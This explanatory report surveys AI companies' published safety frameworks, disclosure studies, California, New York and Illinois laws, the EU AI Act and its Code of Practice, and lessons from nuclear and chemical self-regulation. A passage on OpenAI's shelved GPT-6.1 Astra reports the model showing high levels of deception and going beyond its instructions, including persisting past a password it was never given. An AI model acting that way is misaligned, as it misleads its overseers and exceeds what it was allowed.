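The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve signatories in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It named six others that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, the other two signatories, are in neither group. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

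SaferAI rated AI companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

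SaferAI calls risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures whether it is within that limit, the weakest area. The median score was 17%, about the same as the 16% for identifying risks, but even combining the companies' best answers would have given only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Almost none described a way to look for dangers that were not already on its list. On governance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

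These scores measure published promises. A company with careful internal testing but a short framework would score badly, while one with clearly defined thresholds could score well even if they were far too high. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, though SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score.

A company may not follow the policy it publishes. SaferAI reports that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025, and the final version of the framework, published that August, no longer contained the thresholds.

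*Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) summarises a Partnership on AI study of what 13 developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, do after releasing a model. Pratt and Tanjaya broke the Partnership's four practices for documenting a model's effects into 19 activities, then searched more than 150 papers, websites and reports for evidence of them. They found that several leading organisations were working out what to share and how, while the rest were slow to start. The public knew more than ever about how people use the models and how the models might affect jobs, but did not know how common harms or serious incidents were.

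A developer can publish usage figures without embarrassment, but publishing a count of serious incidents might lead to lawsuits. The Partnership was also measuring progress against its own recommendations, and several of the developers are members, so it had some reason to present progress favorably. This makes the gaps it reported more credible.

### What other companies say about themselves

Few companies build frontier models, but thousands use AI. For its November 2025 analysis, the Partnership on AI read more than 200 formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others, mostly very large ones. The results show what companies prefer to discuss:

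| Topic in formal reports | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of breaking laws or facing liability | 88% | 80% |
| Commitment to responsible AI | 88% | 40% |
| Board involvement in AI | 60% | 56% |
| Effects on workers | 44% | 20% |
| Risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI | 44% | 16% |
| Concerns that outsiders have raised | 12% | 8% |

Companies wrote most about risks to themselves, perhaps because US securities rules require them to describe material risks to investors. None of the formal reports disclosed the risks of specific AI models, and they contained few figures. The percentages are generous because the Partnership decided borderline cases in companies' favor and counted whether a report mentioned a topic, not how well it covered it.

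The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers far more companies, 2,972 in eleven sectors. The Foundation used a language model to read their public documents and fill in a questionnaire, recording only explicit statements. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

About 44% of the companies said they had an AI strategy, and 40% reported oversight by a board or committee. Only 13% said they followed a formal AI governance framework. (One page of the report gives 28.7%, but the rest is consistent with 13%.) About 72% reported no AI impact assessment, and 12.4% reported a policy for human oversight of AI. A register of the AI models in use, one of the simplest controls, appeared in the documents of just 2.7%.

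A company that tests its AI carefully and publishes nothing looks the same in this data as one that does no testing. The true figures are therefore probably higher, but nobody can tell by how much. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 16.4% reported independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6% of the smallest companies.

The same data gives a rough figure for use of the NIST framework. Of the 13% of companies that named a framework, 12% named NIST's. That is about 46 companies, or 1.6% of the whole sample. Even if all 46 were among the 600 North American companies, they would make up less than 8% of that group. NIST keeps no register of users, and the framework may well influence companies that never mention it in public.

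About 10% of the companies that named a framework, or some 39 companies, chose an ISO/IEC standard on AI. They do not necessarily hold a certificate, and a company that holds one may not mention it. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are hard to count reliably because many separate certifiers issue them. Some large suppliers have announced theirs, including Amazon Web Services in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate shows that an outsider has checked a company's procedures, but it provides little information about any product.

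Among the companies that named a framework, 53% chose the EU AI Act, although nearly half of those operate outside the EU. The Act is a law, but most of its rules for high-risk uses did not yet apply. The Foundation concludes that companies are much more likely to follow a framework that has legal force. That inference is reasonable, though some of these companies may have named the Act only because it is the best-known text.

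### Decisions that a standard may have changed

The best evidence that a company takes a standard seriously is that the standard changed one of its decisions. Anthropic's own policy changed how it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it did not prevent the release. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in the policy, so it released the model with stronger security and with filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

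#### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

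According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when a program crashes and the model keeps looking for the fault, but dangerous when the model keeps trying to get past a password it was never given.

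Giving up a planned launch costs money, so this is good evidence that internal tests can affect a release, but weaker evidence that a standard did. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders cannot tell from this where the bar was or whether OpenAI had set it before the tests. OpenAI had other reasons to hold back. Customers do not want a model that deceives them, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a new model.

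Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, welcomed OpenAI's decision to scrap the rollout of its new model, but argued that without mandatory safety and testing standards, the public is only trusting AI companies to do the right thing. In the same post, reproduced on a news forum by lamplighter (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, he also said he was still waiting for answers about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, whose release he had asked OpenAI to reconsider. His argument holds even if OpenAI made the right choice, because no US regulator would have had to approve the new model if OpenAI's managers had decided to launch it.

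#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish regular reports on risk.

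Critics see this as a company abandoning a promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The organisers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns against.

Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would not stop the others. But rivals and governments could also cite its promise as proof that a leading developer thought such a limit workable. Anthropic later delayed training a model by at least six weeks without any such promise. Outsiders can welcome a delay like that but can't rely on one when making plans.

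SaferAI had already found that some companies weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why. Few readers would notice a sentence missing from a long policy, and without a list of changes they cannot easily tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens it.

### Three American states

California was the first state to give these frameworks legal force. Its law SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement addresses the problem SaferAI found, at least for the document the law covers.

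The developer must also explain how it takes account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practice. Texts such as NIST's framework and the Frontier Model Forum's reports therefore have a limited legal role, although a developer does not have to follow them.

SaferAI notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to test every model for 200 hours breaks that promise if it stops at 150, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" testing. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises and to keep their most ambitious ones in a separate document. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its voluntary policy alongside it. In February, Anthropic changed the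 voluntary policy, which SaferAI judged the more comprehensive of the two.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. The news site The Paypers reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

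Illinois requires outside audits, which the other two do not. Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

All three laws require developers to publish and report information, and the Illinois law also requires them to be audited. None requires a developer to get a state's permission before releasing a model, and all three largely leave it to the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

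### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

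The Act describes these duties in a few lines. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance by other means.

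Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria, so by signing, Mistral took on a duty in Europe that it had not fulfilled after Seoul. The Code is also more specific about management than most of the company frameworks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret one of the Code's commitments, identifies four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

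The head of a product team might be responsible for the risk that a new model helps hackers, while a risk officer checks how the team manages it. Internal auditors would test whether both are doing their jobs, and a committee of the board would supervise them all. Each person needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. Banks similarly divide the work among model developers, validators and auditors, and the Commission's report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. By contrast, only four of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored mentioned a senior risk officer or a similar role.

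Following the Code does not guarantee compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a company meets the Act. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU's Official Journal publishes references to them. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

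The Commission can impose fines, so its questions are harder for companies to ignore than a senator's letter. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

### The high-risk rules and their missing standards

The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to particular high-risk uses. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and safety components in transport among these. The Act also lists emergency patient triage, so it would cover the hospital group's vendor if the vendor sold the tool in Europe.

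The vendor would have to run a risk management process throughout the tool's life, use suitable data, keep records, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It would also have to test the tool against measures and probability thresholds it had set beforehand, so it could not choose a limit of 70 missed patients after seeing a result of 60. The vendor would still choose this limit itself, though the authorities could challenge it.

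For most listed uses, the company assesses its own compliance. Products such as medical devices generally go through their existing checks, often done by a notified body. These provisions largely exclude aircraft, and EASA is writing its own AI rules for aviation.

These requirements were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The EU postponed both dates in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which received the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). (The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May, but the Parliament itself did not vote until June.)

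| Rules | Apply from | Compulsory steps | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
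| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents | AI Office can demand information and test models |
| EU, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Manage risk, test, keep records, allow human oversight | Mostly self-assessment |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same | The product's existing procedure, often a notified body |

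A triage tool can fall under both of the last two rows, as a listed use and as a medical device. A cautious vendor would work towards the earlier date.

One reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that would turn the high-risk requirements into practical instructions. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. Without the standards, a vendor has to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, without knowing whether the authorities will agree.

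The first harmonised standard was published in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a Spanish engineering news report, identifies it as EN 18286:2026 and says the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work. A triage vendor can now follow a recognised method for its procedures, but the standards that would help it judge the tool itself are still being prepared.

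The drafting process has also drawn criticism. Most of the experts on such committees come from companies, which can afford to send them, and the public often cannot see the drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent. Companies that follow these standards gain a legal advantage, so the public has a stronger claim to know who wrote them than it would for a purely voluntary text.

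Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement only gained time and that the other changes are mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU missed a chance to fix this. Supporters of strict enforcement worry that companies will use the extra months to lobby for weaker rules. The delay is easy to defend if the remaining standards arrive well before December 2027. If they don't, companies will face the same uncertainty, and the EU will have gone 16 more months without the protection of the rules on listed uses.

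The Omnibus lets the Commission limit the AI Act's application where the law on medical devices or certain other products already has similar requirements for AI, so that manufacturers do not have to satisfy both. This could spare the triage vendor a second set of documents. It would also make the quality of medical device law more important, because the AI Act would no longer fill its gaps.

### Why some voluntary standards last

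Other industries wrote their own safety rules long before AI companies did, with widely varying results. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care. The main trade association required every member to commit to it, but at first nobody outside the companies checked compliance, and the association did not punish members that failed to comply. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies that had not joined. Membership may have protected weak performers by making them look respectable. The association later required outside certification.

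The American nuclear industry did better. Within months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experts from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant. The institute shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so those whose plants get poor grades have to explain them to their peers. The plants' insurer also takes the grades into account when setting premiums.

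Even this private oversight had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The owner acted only after the federal regulator used its power to shut the plant down in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and senior executives left.

Payment rules can also push organisations to follow voluntary standards. Hospital accreditation in the United States began as a voluntary scheme. In 1965 Congress decided that accredited hospitals would generally count as meeting the conditions for payment under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Few hospitals could then afford to ignore the accreditor, now called the Joint Commission. Its guidance on AI is still voluntary, but hospitals would have a strong reason to follow it if it became part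 of accreditation.

The Seoul commitments looked more like the early version of Responsible Care, since nobody inspected the signatories or penalised those that published nothing. The Code of Practice and the Illinois audits add some of the nuclear scheme's features, but a difference in competition will be hard to remove. American nuclear plants in the 1980s mostly belonged to regional monopolies, which could share their failures without losing customers to one another and knew that another serious accident anywhere could close them all. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one company's failure may send business to its rivals.
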